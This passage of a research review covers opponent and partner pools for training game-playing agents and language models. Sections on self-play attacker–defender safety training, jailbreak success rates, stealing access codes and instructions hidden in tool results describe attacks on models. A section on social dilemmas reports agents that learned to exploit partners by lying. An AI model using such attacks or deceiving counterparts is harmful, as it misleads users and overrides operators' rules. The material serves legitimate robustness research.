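The most direct test of what a pool should contain comes from *Alpha-Kitten*, which trains agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck. Two players take turns playing action cards and then drawing from a pile that contains one Exploding Kitten. Anyone who draws it without a Defuse card loses. Neither player can see the other's hand. The agents are small neural networks that take the game state as 512 numbers, and language models appear only as test opponents.

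In most of the training recipes, a network first learned to imitate six teachers, five from earlier training and one hand-written bot. It then played 1.25 million games in a league that began with a set of fixed opponents. Every 10,000 games, a frozen snapshot of the network joined the league permanently. By the end, the league held roughly 125 snapshots and at most 30 fixed opponents.

One recipe added a floor for fixed opponents to counteract this. The program had a 40% chance of drawing the next opponent from the fixed ones only, and otherwise it drew from the whole pool. Fixed opponents also came up in the whole-pool draws, so their share of games ended at 58% to 60%, compared with about 30% for a similar pool with no floor. Using that 30% for the whole-pool draws gives an expected share of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

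Each of the five recipes ran twice, once with GRPO and once with PPO in the league. The 20 highest-rated agents then met in a playoff of 2,000 games per pair and also played two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received exactly the same information as the agents, but as text. In the table, a lower score for the language models means a stronger agent, and a playoff rank of 1 is best.

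| Fixed opponents in the league | Agents in the top 20 | Language models' score | Average playoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 varied, no floor | 5 | 14.8% | 14.0 |
| 30 varied, 40% floor | 3 | 7.3% | 17.7 |
| 26 earlier GRPO agents | 9 | 11.6% | 5.4 |
| 26 earlier PPO agents | 1 | 13.0% | 18.0 |
| Random player only, no teachers | 2 | 12.4% | 10.0 |

The top two rows differ only in the floor. Adding the floor cut the language models' score from 14.8% to 7.3%, but the three agents produced with it finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Across all 20 agents, playoff rank was almost uncorrelated with rank against the language models (−0.12).

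*Alpha-Kitten* suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own snapshots learns to beat strong players with a similar style, while one that often meets very different opponents learns to cope with unfamiliar play. Another possibility is that the floor taught the agents to punish weak play. The earlier agents in the pool had trained only against a random player, and the language models were weak too. Qwen won exactly half of its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66%. The playoff opponents were strong and familiar in style, whereas the language models were weak and unfamiliar, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. An outside opponent as strong as the trained agents would have helped to separate them.

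The agents with the floor also did best against the random player and the hand-written bot. The paper counts both as outside opponents, but both were in that recipe's training pool, so only the results against the language models show how well the agents handle opponents they did not train against.

The pool of earlier GRPO agents did best in the playoff, supplying eight of the top ten. The matching pool of PPO agents had the worst average rank, with a single agent in 18th place, so the results don't show that a pool built from one algorithm produces stronger agents. The recipes also differed in their teachers, so the pool may not be responsible for either result.

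The trade-off between the two kinds of opponent looks avoidable. The playoff champion came from the GRPO pool, won all 19 of its matches and beat the language models in 92.2% of games. The agents with the floor beat them in 92.5% to 92.8% of games, a difference well within the margin of error.

Every run used the same random seed, and the agents listed for each recipe are snapshots from a single run. The difference between 14.8% and 7.3% is therefore a difference between two training runs, however many games the agents played afterwards. Recipes with more fixed opponents also did not always do better against the language models. The recipe in the bottom row played its one fixed opponent in only about 3% of its last games, yet the language models scored less against its agents than against those from the recipe with 30 varied opponents and no floor.

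### Opponents made from prompts

One language model can play every opponent in a pool if its system prompt describes a different strategy each time, so the opponents don't need to be trained separately. Cai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct this way for every opponent in six-round games of rock-paper-scissors and in two-player Limit Texas Hold'em. In rock-paper-scissors, one strategy is to look up the next move in a table according to what both players did last. In poker, one strategy is to check and call in the early betting rounds, then raise as far as the rules allow on the turn, the third of four rounds, with any pair or draw.

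Experienced players wrote the initial strategies, and a language model standardised them and produced variants. Annotators then ran short pilot games to check whether the opponent followed its prompt, and they revised or dropped any strategy that it did not follow reliably. Developers could easily skip this check, but without it the pool may contain fewer distinct opponents than prompts, because the model may ignore some of the prompts.

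The final pool had 32 training and 32 held-out strategies for rock-paper-scissors, and 45 training and 9 held-out strategies for poker. Cai and colleagues split them by mechanism instead of at random. A random split would have been an easier test, because variants of one initial strategy could have landed in both sets. The held-out strategies have the same general aims as the training ones, but they act on different triggers or become apparent at a different stage of the game. For example, the held-out poker players include more that start passively and suddenly apply pressure later. The researchers also had the strategies play each other to check that both sets covered a wide range of difficulty.

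This system freezes the player's weights and trains a second model, which reads each finished game and writes up to 512 tokens of notes for the player to use in the next one. GRPO trains this second model in groups of 16 attempts against one opponent, with the result of the next game as the reward. The table gives average scores over five games against the same opponent. The score in rock-paper-scissors is rounds won minus rounds lost. In poker it is chips won, and each deal is played from both seats.

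| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Notes from the untrained model | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy by a human expert | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained model | 3.28 | 2.03 |

In a separate ranking against only held-out opponents, the trained model came first in both games, with Elo ratings of 1590 and 1762 (every method starts at 1500). Its notes also helped Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger player that was not used in training. With the notes, the larger player scored 3.27 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.31 in poker.

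The notes helped the player more than an accurate description of the opponent did. The player evidently had trouble turning a correct description into good moves, and the trained model had learned to write instructions the player could follow. The skill that generalised to new opponents was finding and using their habits, much as the adaptive rock-paper-scissors player in the previous section did, rather than playing one strategy that beats everybody.

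This approach depends on opponents having habits and keeping them. In poker, the score fell from 2.03 to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and to 1.21 when it changed every two. It was 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own notes. These scores are still far above those of a player without notes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with notes on an earlier opponent scored 2.56 against a new one, compared with 3.28 when it started afresh.

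Cai and colleagues did not train a version on a smaller or more uniform pool, so their results can't show how much the variety contributed. All the opponents also share one underlying model, so any behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as misjudging the same kind of hand, is the same in training and testing.

### One training opponent or four

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, in a strategy game in which a language model runs an economy and an army through text. The three basic types of unit beat one another in a cycle: marauders beat soldiers, soldiers beat strikers, and strikers beat marauders. The student models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which had finished 18th and 14th in a tournament of 18 models.

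The students' weights never changed. After every four games, a stronger model read the records and wrote a handbook of at most eight lessons, which went into the student's prompt for the next games. The training opponents were four simple scripted bots. Each student trained against each bot alone and against all four in rotation, and then played 80 games on five maps against eight language models. The table gives its wins after three and six rounds of training. The bottom row is calculated from the four single-bot rows.

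| Training opponent | Luna, 3 rounds | Luna, 6 rounds | Haiku, 3 rounds | Haiku, 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bot | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Defensive bot | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| Economy bot | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Rush bot | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| All four | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Average of the single bots | 46.8 | 37.3 | 16.8 | 16.0 |

Training on all four bots never gave the best result. After six rounds it came second for Luna, behind the Defensive bot, and third for Haiku. But it beat the average result of training on a single bot in all four columns, so a developer who had to guess which bot to use would on average have done better with the mixture.

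The Defensive bot's success is partly luck. It builds only ordinary soldiers, so the handbook recommends marauders, and many language models happen to rely on ordinary soldiers too. The Economy bot builds only marauders, so Luna's handbook recommended strikers. Luna lost its first four training games against this bot and won the next twenty, but then won just 23 of 80 against the language models, where 83% of the hits by its basic units were in unfavourable match-ups. The handbook had overfitted to the training opponent. The strength of the test opponents cannot explain the poor result, because Luna won 63 games against the same eight models with a different handbook.

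Luna won every training game against the Rush bot from the second round onwards, so the teacher saw only wins. The teacher's advice drifted, and its recommended limit on workers rose from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24. Luna's wins against the language models fell from 63 to 44. The x(1 − x) rule would have reduced the Rush bot's weight to zero.

With all four bots, Luna's handbook had no standard army and included an instruction to scout before deciding what to build, as one would hope from a mixed pool. But there was only one training run for each student and regime, and the 19-game drop with the Rush bot is larger than the 13-game gap between the mixture and the best single bot. There is some evidence that mixed training gives repeatable results, at least for Haiku. Artiles and colleagues repeated a longer version of Haiku's mixed training three times, and each run produced the same basic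 plan and won five or six of ten games against Claude Sonnet 5.

It is also unclear whether the comparison applies to fine-tuning. Eight lessons in a prompt can cover only a limited number of special cases, and a student can disregard a lesson that doesn't fit the situation, but an agent can't disregard a habit trained into its weights.

### The size of the pool

A larger pool should cover more kinds of opponent, but it leaves fewer games against each. Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI-LLM COLLABORATIVE ALIGNMENT VIA STACKELBERG GAMES*, tried pools of four, six and eight language models. These models compete in a looser sense than players of a game. Two models answer the same instruction, the rest of the pool scores the answers, and all the models then train on the outcome.

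After training on mathematics problems, the pool of four scored 0.875, the pool of six 0.880 and the pool of eight 0.865, compared with 0.857 for the study's single-model baseline. Hahn and colleagues conclude that a moderate size is preferable and suggest that a very large pool dilutes the competition each model gets. Their data hardly support a preference, because the confidence intervals on this benchmark extend about 0.02 either way, which is more than the spread between the three sizes. Their main results also list 0.884 for an eight-model pool on the same benchmark, so details of the set-up may matter as much as the number of models.

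The evidence better supports the reading that adding models did not reliably help. This makes sense if the new models resemble the existing ones, as they might in a pool of snapshots. It also fits the view in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* that a few harnesses that differ in useful ways are better than many similar ones.

The same study compared ways of pairing models by reputation, a running score of past contests. Always choosing the opponent with the most different reputation gave the lowest score, 0.861, while always choosing the closest gave 0.875. This is consistent with the case for even matches, but the gap is again small, and these runs lasted only two rounds of training.

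### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In safety training, the opponent is someone who tries to get a harmful answer out of the model. Developers usually collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them, and repeat this when new attacks appear. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model as both attacker and defender at the same time. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate model judges the result. Some requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

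The method has a guarantee like that of fictitious play. Suppose the defender's reward ranges from −1 to 1 and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can get zero by always refusing, so at an equilibrium it must average at least zero. If some request still drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending that request every time, so this would not be an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, therefore, no request draws an answer that the judge considers unsafe.

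The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and what counts as "unsafe" depends on the judge. Training in practice also uses extra reward terms, so the actual game differs somewhat from the one in the proof.

The experiments compared this defender with one trained on a fixed set of attacks. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded on three test sets, and how often the model helped with harmless requests that looked suspicious. Both trained versions also received the same supervised training to preserve their conversational ability.

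| Training | Attacks that succeeded, WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Learning attacker | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

The defender that faced a learning attacker was clearly more robust on these tests, but it refused slightly more harmless requests. On a fourth set of attacks, the two defenders did about equally well (10.4% with fixed attacks and 10.6% with a learning attacker). The defender trained against fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them during training, so its weaker results elsewhere look like opponent overfitting.

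Training against a fixed opponent harmed the attacker in the same way. It used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks when the defender was fixed, but no tactic made up more than 30% when the defender learned too. Training does little to push an attacker towards new tactics while the old one still works, which may be why a league needs its main agents to keep learning and can't rely on exploiters alone.

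The defender was still far from meeting the guarantee. An automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded against 76% of its targets before the training and 66% after it. Liu and colleagues train the defender against only the current attacker, without a pool of earlier ones. Singh's grid-game players learned together in a similar way and seem to have forgotten how to deal with anyone else. Training against frozen attackers as well would be the obvious safeguard, but the experiments do not test this. When neither version had the extra supervised training, learning together took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, mainly because the model has to write the attacks during training.

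## Pools of partners in games that are not zero-sum

An attacker and a defender want opposite things, but a deployed agent shares some interests with most of the parties it deals with, as a buyer does with a seller. It can fail with such a partner even when neither is trying to beat the other.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent could in principle use self-play to learn an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit. When players' interests overlap, the best result an agent can guarantee with every possible partner is often far worse than what a good partnership would achieve. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If self-play settles on each habit half the time, every agent passes its training partner safely, but agents from separate runs collide in half their meetings. More self-play would not help,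 because neither habit is better than the other.

A pool of partners can also teach an agent the wrong way to treat others. If most partners concede whatever the agent does, training rewards the agent for exploiting them. The agent gets no practice in dealing with cheating if none of its partners ever cheat.

### Private conventions and fictitious co-play

Much of the work on private conventions uses Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. The players are small neural networks, not language models. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves and "drastically worse" when paired with a model of human play. Agents that train together can settle on a routine that makes no sense to anyone else, and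 keep following it when a human partner doesn't play the expected part.

The standard remedy is fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Keep three snapshots of each: the untrained network, the network when it reaches half its final reward, and the finished one.
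2. Freeze all of these and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the snapshots of each run differ in skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them, and in effect it learns a best response to the whole pool. Strouse and colleagues drew partners with equal probability, without the prioritised sampling that competitive leagues use.

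They tested the method with partners held out of training. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Partners in training | Model of human play | New self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three snapshots | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three snapshots, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

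The earlier snapshots required no extra training, and they helped more than varying the network design. The last column makes the method look better than it is, because untrained networks were also in the training pool, but this doesn't explain the gain with the model of human play. Snapshots seem to have been more useful here than in *Alpha-Kitten*, possibly because they came from 32 separate runs instead of one.

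Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average (p < 0.001 against every alternative), and participants preferred it as a partner. It also used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It outperformed an agent trained with a model of human play, but that model was built from half of just 25 recorded games, so the result doesn't show that human data is unhelpful.

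Adding random seeds to a pool does not produce every kind of partner, because all the agents are trained on the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to earn reward, so every well-trained agent in the pool makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup instead, and the fictitious co-play agent trained with this pool then spoils that plan.

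Another approach is to search deliberately for different conventions. CoMeDi does this by training each new partner to do badly with the existing ones. On its own, this would encourage partners to sabotage the game whenever they detect a stranger, so CoMeDi includes a safeguard. In the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi was the only method that scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The convention that plain self-play finds worked well in only half of the convention-specific situations.

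### The make-up of a pool in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose an agent trains on ten-round games with a pool of two kinds of partner. Some are unconditional cooperators, and the others play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy the agent's previous move.

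An agent that always defects earns 10 × 5 = 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 against either. If a share r of the pool plays tit-for-tat, defecting earns more on average when

14r + 50(1 − r) > 30

which means when r is below 20/36, or about 56%. Defection therefore wins unless more than about 56% of the pool retaliates. A developer could fill nearly half a pool with tit-for-tat players and still train an agent to defect against everyone.

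This comparison covers only two strategies, and reinforcement learning can find others. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32 against both kinds of partner, which lowers the threshold to 50%. An agent can also test its partner. It defects in round one, cooperates in round two and watches what the partner does in round two. If the partner cooperates, the agent defects for the rest of the game, and otherwise it cooperates. The table gives the agent's total payoff:

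| Agent | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Equal mix of these two | Partner that never forgives a defection | Partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 32 | 14 | 10 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Tests, then adapts | 48 | 29 | 38.5 | 5 | 1 |

The testing agent does best in the equal mix because it recognises both kinds of partner. It earns 5 against an unfamiliar partner that responds to any defection by defecting in every later round, because it defects in the first round and cooperates after that. Like the adaptive rock-paper-scissors player, it can handle only the kinds of opponent in its pool.

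The pool also gives the agent no incentive to learn to defend itself against defection. Always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat earn the same with each training partner, so the reward can't favour one strategy over the other. The two strategies differ only when the agent meets a persistent defector, where tit-for-tat earns 9 and unconditional cooperation earns nothing.

### Moral rewards and the choice of games

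A developer can change the reward instead of the pool. *MoralReason* (2025) reviews an early attempt by Tennant and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a language model on a repeated social dilemma, a game in which acting selfishly benefits each player but hurts the group. Some of their rewards were utilitarian, based on everyone's payoff, and others were deontological, with a penalty for breaking a moral rule. The model trained against a fixed tit-for-tat player or another learning model, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple two-player games. *MoralReason* objects that training was long and that the test games were too similar to the training game to establish generalisation. Testing on new games also does not show how the model would treat unfamiliar partners.

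*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to tasks less similar to the training. Its model trained only on numerical games with several players, without any moral language, and then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on iterated public goods games, in which a group repeatedly decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The complexity of the games also had to match the model's ability.

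One possible reason is that the agent plays a public goods game with several partners at once, so it meets some variety within a single rollout. Other differences between the games, such as how much an agent gains by acting selfishly, could also explain the result. The 35% figure is the best case, not an average.

Practice on games can also make agents perform worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a curriculum of progressively more complex games, after which the agents' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment were 27.4% lower. But in a four-player stag hunt, where the best outcome requires everyone to cooperate, letting each player send a one-word message raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Being able to announce an intention may partly make up for language-model agents' lack of a shared convention.

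### Ordinary reinforcement learning on social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, show what happens when language models train on social dilemmas by self-play with the usual reward, each player's own payoff. They used three games of ten rounds:

- A prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example above. The prompt calls the actions A and B and does not name the game.
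- A game of dividing hats, books and balls, in which both players know what each item is worth to the other.
- Trust-and-Split, in which the players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on private rock-paper-scissors hands.

In Trust-and-Split, the best joint plan is to give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns an average of 50 per player per round. If both players claim everything, each gets half the coins and the average is (50 + 5) ÷ 2 = 27.5.

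Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended at the greedy payoff in every game, although they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

A new agent learned to exploit a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, within about 50 steps of training against it. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano was also exploitable, though this was shown in only one run. A fixed cooperative opponent gave the agent the same incentive as the unconditional cooperators in the worked example.

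### Advantage Alignment and its test opponents

To get cooperation without gullibility, Piche and colleagues adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed before its use on language models. It is a form of opponent shaping, which means training an agent to take account of how its actions influence what the other player learns. For each turn t, the method replaces the agent's advantage A¹ with

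A¹(t) + β · γ · A²(t) · [sum over earlier turns k of γ^(t−k) · A¹(k)]

where A² is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ makes older turns count for less. The bracket is positive if the game has been going well for the agent and negative if it has been going badly.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the only earlier turn had an advantage of +2 for the agent, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 2.43 and the total is +1.43, so training encourages cooperation. If the earlier turn had an advantage of −2, the total is −3.43 and training discourages it. The agent learns to return good treatment and to stop helping a partner who exploits it. The calculation requires the partner's rewards during training, but the trained agent sees only its own side of the game.

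Piche and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained this way with copies of themselves and with cooperative and greedy partners. Simple scripts played the cooperative and greedy partners in the first two games. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy partner came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cooperative one from training on the sum of both players' rewards. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the first-named player's payoff first:

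| Pairing | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Greedy with itself | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The agents lost only a little to greedy partners, whereas unconditional cooperators lost heavily. The agents still took some advantage of partners who always cooperated, so a counterpart who gives in easily would do worse with them too. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to a defector.

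In a harder test, new agents trained to maximise their own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split. Over eight seeds, they learned to cooperate because cooperation gave them the highest reward. The test resembles the search for an adversary against KataGo but is far smaller, and a longer search with another method might still find a weakness. None of these opponents was a person or an agent from an independent developer.

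In half of its training games, the agent played against a pool of its own earlier snapshots. Removing the snapshots lowered the average payoff in the game of hats, books and balls from 111.4 to 82.7, about the greedy level, but made little difference in the other two games. When Piche and colleagues kept the snapshots but removed the extra term, every run became greedy in all three games.

The worked example suggests why the snapshots were not enough. If the early snapshots cooperate without retaliating, defecting earns a higher reward, so the agent starts to defect. Later snapshots then defect too, and the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect. A pool made only from the agent's own past may never contain enough partners who reward cooperation and punish defection.

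The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training seeds produced greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output. The Olmo runs used Qwen's settings without retuning, which may partly explain their failure.

### Unfamiliar co-players in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest tested language-model agents on new partners and new situations at the same time. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents from 25 teams. Each team wrote a harness around Gemma 2 9B, including the agent's memory and how it processed observations, without fine-tuning the model. The teams developed their harnesses on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on held-out ones. Any overfitting would therefore be in the harness rather than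 the model's weights.

The scenarios were text simulations of situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. In some, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent and a few were strangers. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how everyone else behaved, which is closer to joining a group with an established convention. A few test scenarios included uncooperative partners.

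The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst to the best possible result in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following a convention each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios, which may indicate overfitting. But the organisers had changed the setting and the number of players as well as the partners, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar partners alone. Gemma 2 9B is also an old, small model that sometimes failed to produce relevant output, so the low scores are weak evidence about current agents. Holding partners back until the final test is still applicable to any model.

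### Varying prompts and opponents in one study

A deployed agent may face a new prompt and a new partner at the same time. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) varied both in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, but in separate experiments. They trained one Gemma 2 2B model, the shaper, to steer another that was learning by ordinary PPO. The learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could benefit from how the learner had changed. In a prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 4, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners playing each other earned 1.00 each.

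The researchers repeated the training with two other prompts. When the prompt set out the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53. When it listed the actions in reverse order, the shaper earned 3.99. They also trained shapers against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99.

These checks show that the training method does not depend on one lucky wording or one kind of starting opponent. They do not test whether a trained agent copes with a new prompt or opponent, because the researchers trained a new shaper for each condition and evaluated it with the prompt and learner it had trained with. An agent that had badly overfitted to its prompt could still pass. To test for prompt overfitting, the researchers would need to freeze the shaper trained on the ordinary prompt and give it the table.

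The experiments can't fully separate the effects of prompts and opponents either. Both players received the table, and it noticeably changed how both behaved at the start of training. The drop from 3.96 to 3.50 could come from the shaper's reading of the table or from facing a learner that behaved differently because of it. Garcia Segura and colleagues also created the opponents with different starting habits by changing the prompt to rename the learner's two actions.

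Separating the effect of varied prompts from that of varied opponents would take four training runs, ideally repeated with several seeds: one prompt and one opponent, many prompts and one opponent, one prompt and many opponents, and many of both. Each trained agent would then play held-out opponents under held-out prompts. If the average scores were 40, 50, 55 and 75 respectively, varied prompts alone would add 10 points, varied opponents alone would add 15, and both together would add 35, so 10 points would come from the combination.

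There is reason to expect such an interaction in repeated games, because an agent learns its partner's past moves from its prompt. A tit-for-tat agent that misreads the record in a new layout can't retaliate correctly, and its losses to a defector would look like opponent overfitting. Piche and colleagues noticed that their agents' behaviour could depend on the requested output format, and chose a single format. Their results with greedy and cooperative partners therefore don't show whether the agents would still reciprocate if a developer rewrote the prompt.

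## When the system prompt must change behaviour

Randomised system prompts prepare an agent to carry on as before when a developer rewrites the prompt. But the developer may want the rewrite to change what the agent does. A system prompt also contains the operator's rules and the agent's role and permissions, and an agent that had learned to ignore those would be unsafe to deploy.

### Rewording and instruction

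Think of a system prompt as a pair (c, w), where c is the set of instructions and w is the way the text expresses them. The developer has two separate goals:

- The agent behaves the same way when w changes and c does not.
- The agent behaves differently when c changes in a way that alters the right action.

An agent that never uses its system prompt will behave consistently however the prompt is worded, but it also cannot respond when the prompt changes the rules. High agreement across prompts is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour unless the test also changes the rules. The smallest useful test has four prompts, with two rules in two wordings each.

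Suppose an online shop's agent handles customers who want a $30 refund for a faulty kettle. Half the training prompts contain the rule "refund up to $50" and half contain "never refund". The developer treats these as variants of one prompt and gives every attempt a reward of 1 if the customer gets the money and 0 otherwise. The table compares the average reward under this scheme with the average when the agent is rewarded for following the rule in its prompt.

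| Agent | Same reward under both prompts | Reward follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always refunds | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never refunds | 0 | 0.5 |
| Obeys its prompt | 0.5 | 1 |

With the unchanged reward, the best policy is to refund everybody, and GRPO would move even an initially obedient agent towards it. If the agent refuses in six of eight attempts under "never refund" and gives a refund in the other two, the refunds get an advantage of +1.73 and the refusals get −0.58. Training then makes disobedience more likely, and the rule ends up affecting the agent's behaviour no more than the blue wall does in Liu and colleagues' household tasks.

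The fix is to set both the prompt and the reward from one variable. For each group of attempts, the training program draws a refund limit, writes it into the prompt in randomly chosen wording, and passes the same limit to the scoring program. The agent receives a reward of 1 for paying a request within the limit or declining one above it. In the same eight attempts under "never refund", each refusal now has an advantage of +0.58 and each payment has one of −1.73.

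The draws still have to include cases where obeying the rule changes the reward. If every customer wants a $30 refund and the limits are $50 and $100, the agent gets the same reward whether it obeys the limit or ignores it. The prompt's wording and format also have to vary independently of the rule. If "never refund" appears only in bulleted prompts, the agent can learn to decline whenever it sees bullets. In supervised fine-tuning, the recorded answer has to change with the rule. PAFT can keep its answers fixed only because its prompts all describe the same task.

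### Training models to follow system prompts

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts that people had written for real assistants. They collected 1,850 from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a free chat service, and held out another 14 for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed each prompt's guardrails, which are rules that a judge can mark as kept or broken. For each prompt, it then wrote about five user messages that conflicted with the rules and five that did not. One prompt casts the model as a duck that may only quack, and a conflicting message orders it to speak English. GPT-4o then answered the messages.

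The researchers used these 18,497 examples, along with other public data, for supervised fine-tuning. They also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. In about a third of the pairs, the worse answer was a reply to the same user message under a different system prompt. That answer might be good under its own prompt, so the model learns from the pair that the right reply depends on the system prompt, as it does from the repaired refund reward. The researchers trained on all the pairs together, so the separate effect of this third is unknown.

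The table gives the percentage of tests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed. The first column covers handwritten messages that fit or conflict with the 14 held-out prompts. In the second, examples of an unrelated task fill the conversation and may distract the model. In the third, users try to break the rules of games and security tasks, and in the fourth, they try to steal or bypass an access code. The last column covers whether the model follows precise instructions about the form of an answer.

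| Further training | Held-out prompts | Distraction | Rule-breaking | Access code | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| Supervised only | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Preferences only | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| Both | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone halved the model's resistance to distraction, and preference training alone made it easier to trick into revealing an access code. Combining the two improved all five scores, but not for every model. When Mu and colleagues added preference training to a Qwen 2.5 7B model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, its access-code score fell from 63.9 to 54.9.

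A small test with agents used only the easiest tasks in the benchmark, and the attacker hid instructions in the results of tool calls. The untrained Llama model carried out 4.2% of the attacker's tasks, and the version with both kinds of training carried out none. The trained version also completed 28.2% of the user's own tasks, compared with 24.9% for the untrained model.

Models still struggled with long lists of rules. The researchers added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to the prompt of an adventure game, and the pass rates of all five commercial and open models approached zero as the list grew, even though no user was trying to break the rules. The real prompts in their collection averaged 5.1 guardrails. The five models, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Asking a model to check and edit its own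 reply had mixed results, and increasing its attention to the system prompt helped little.

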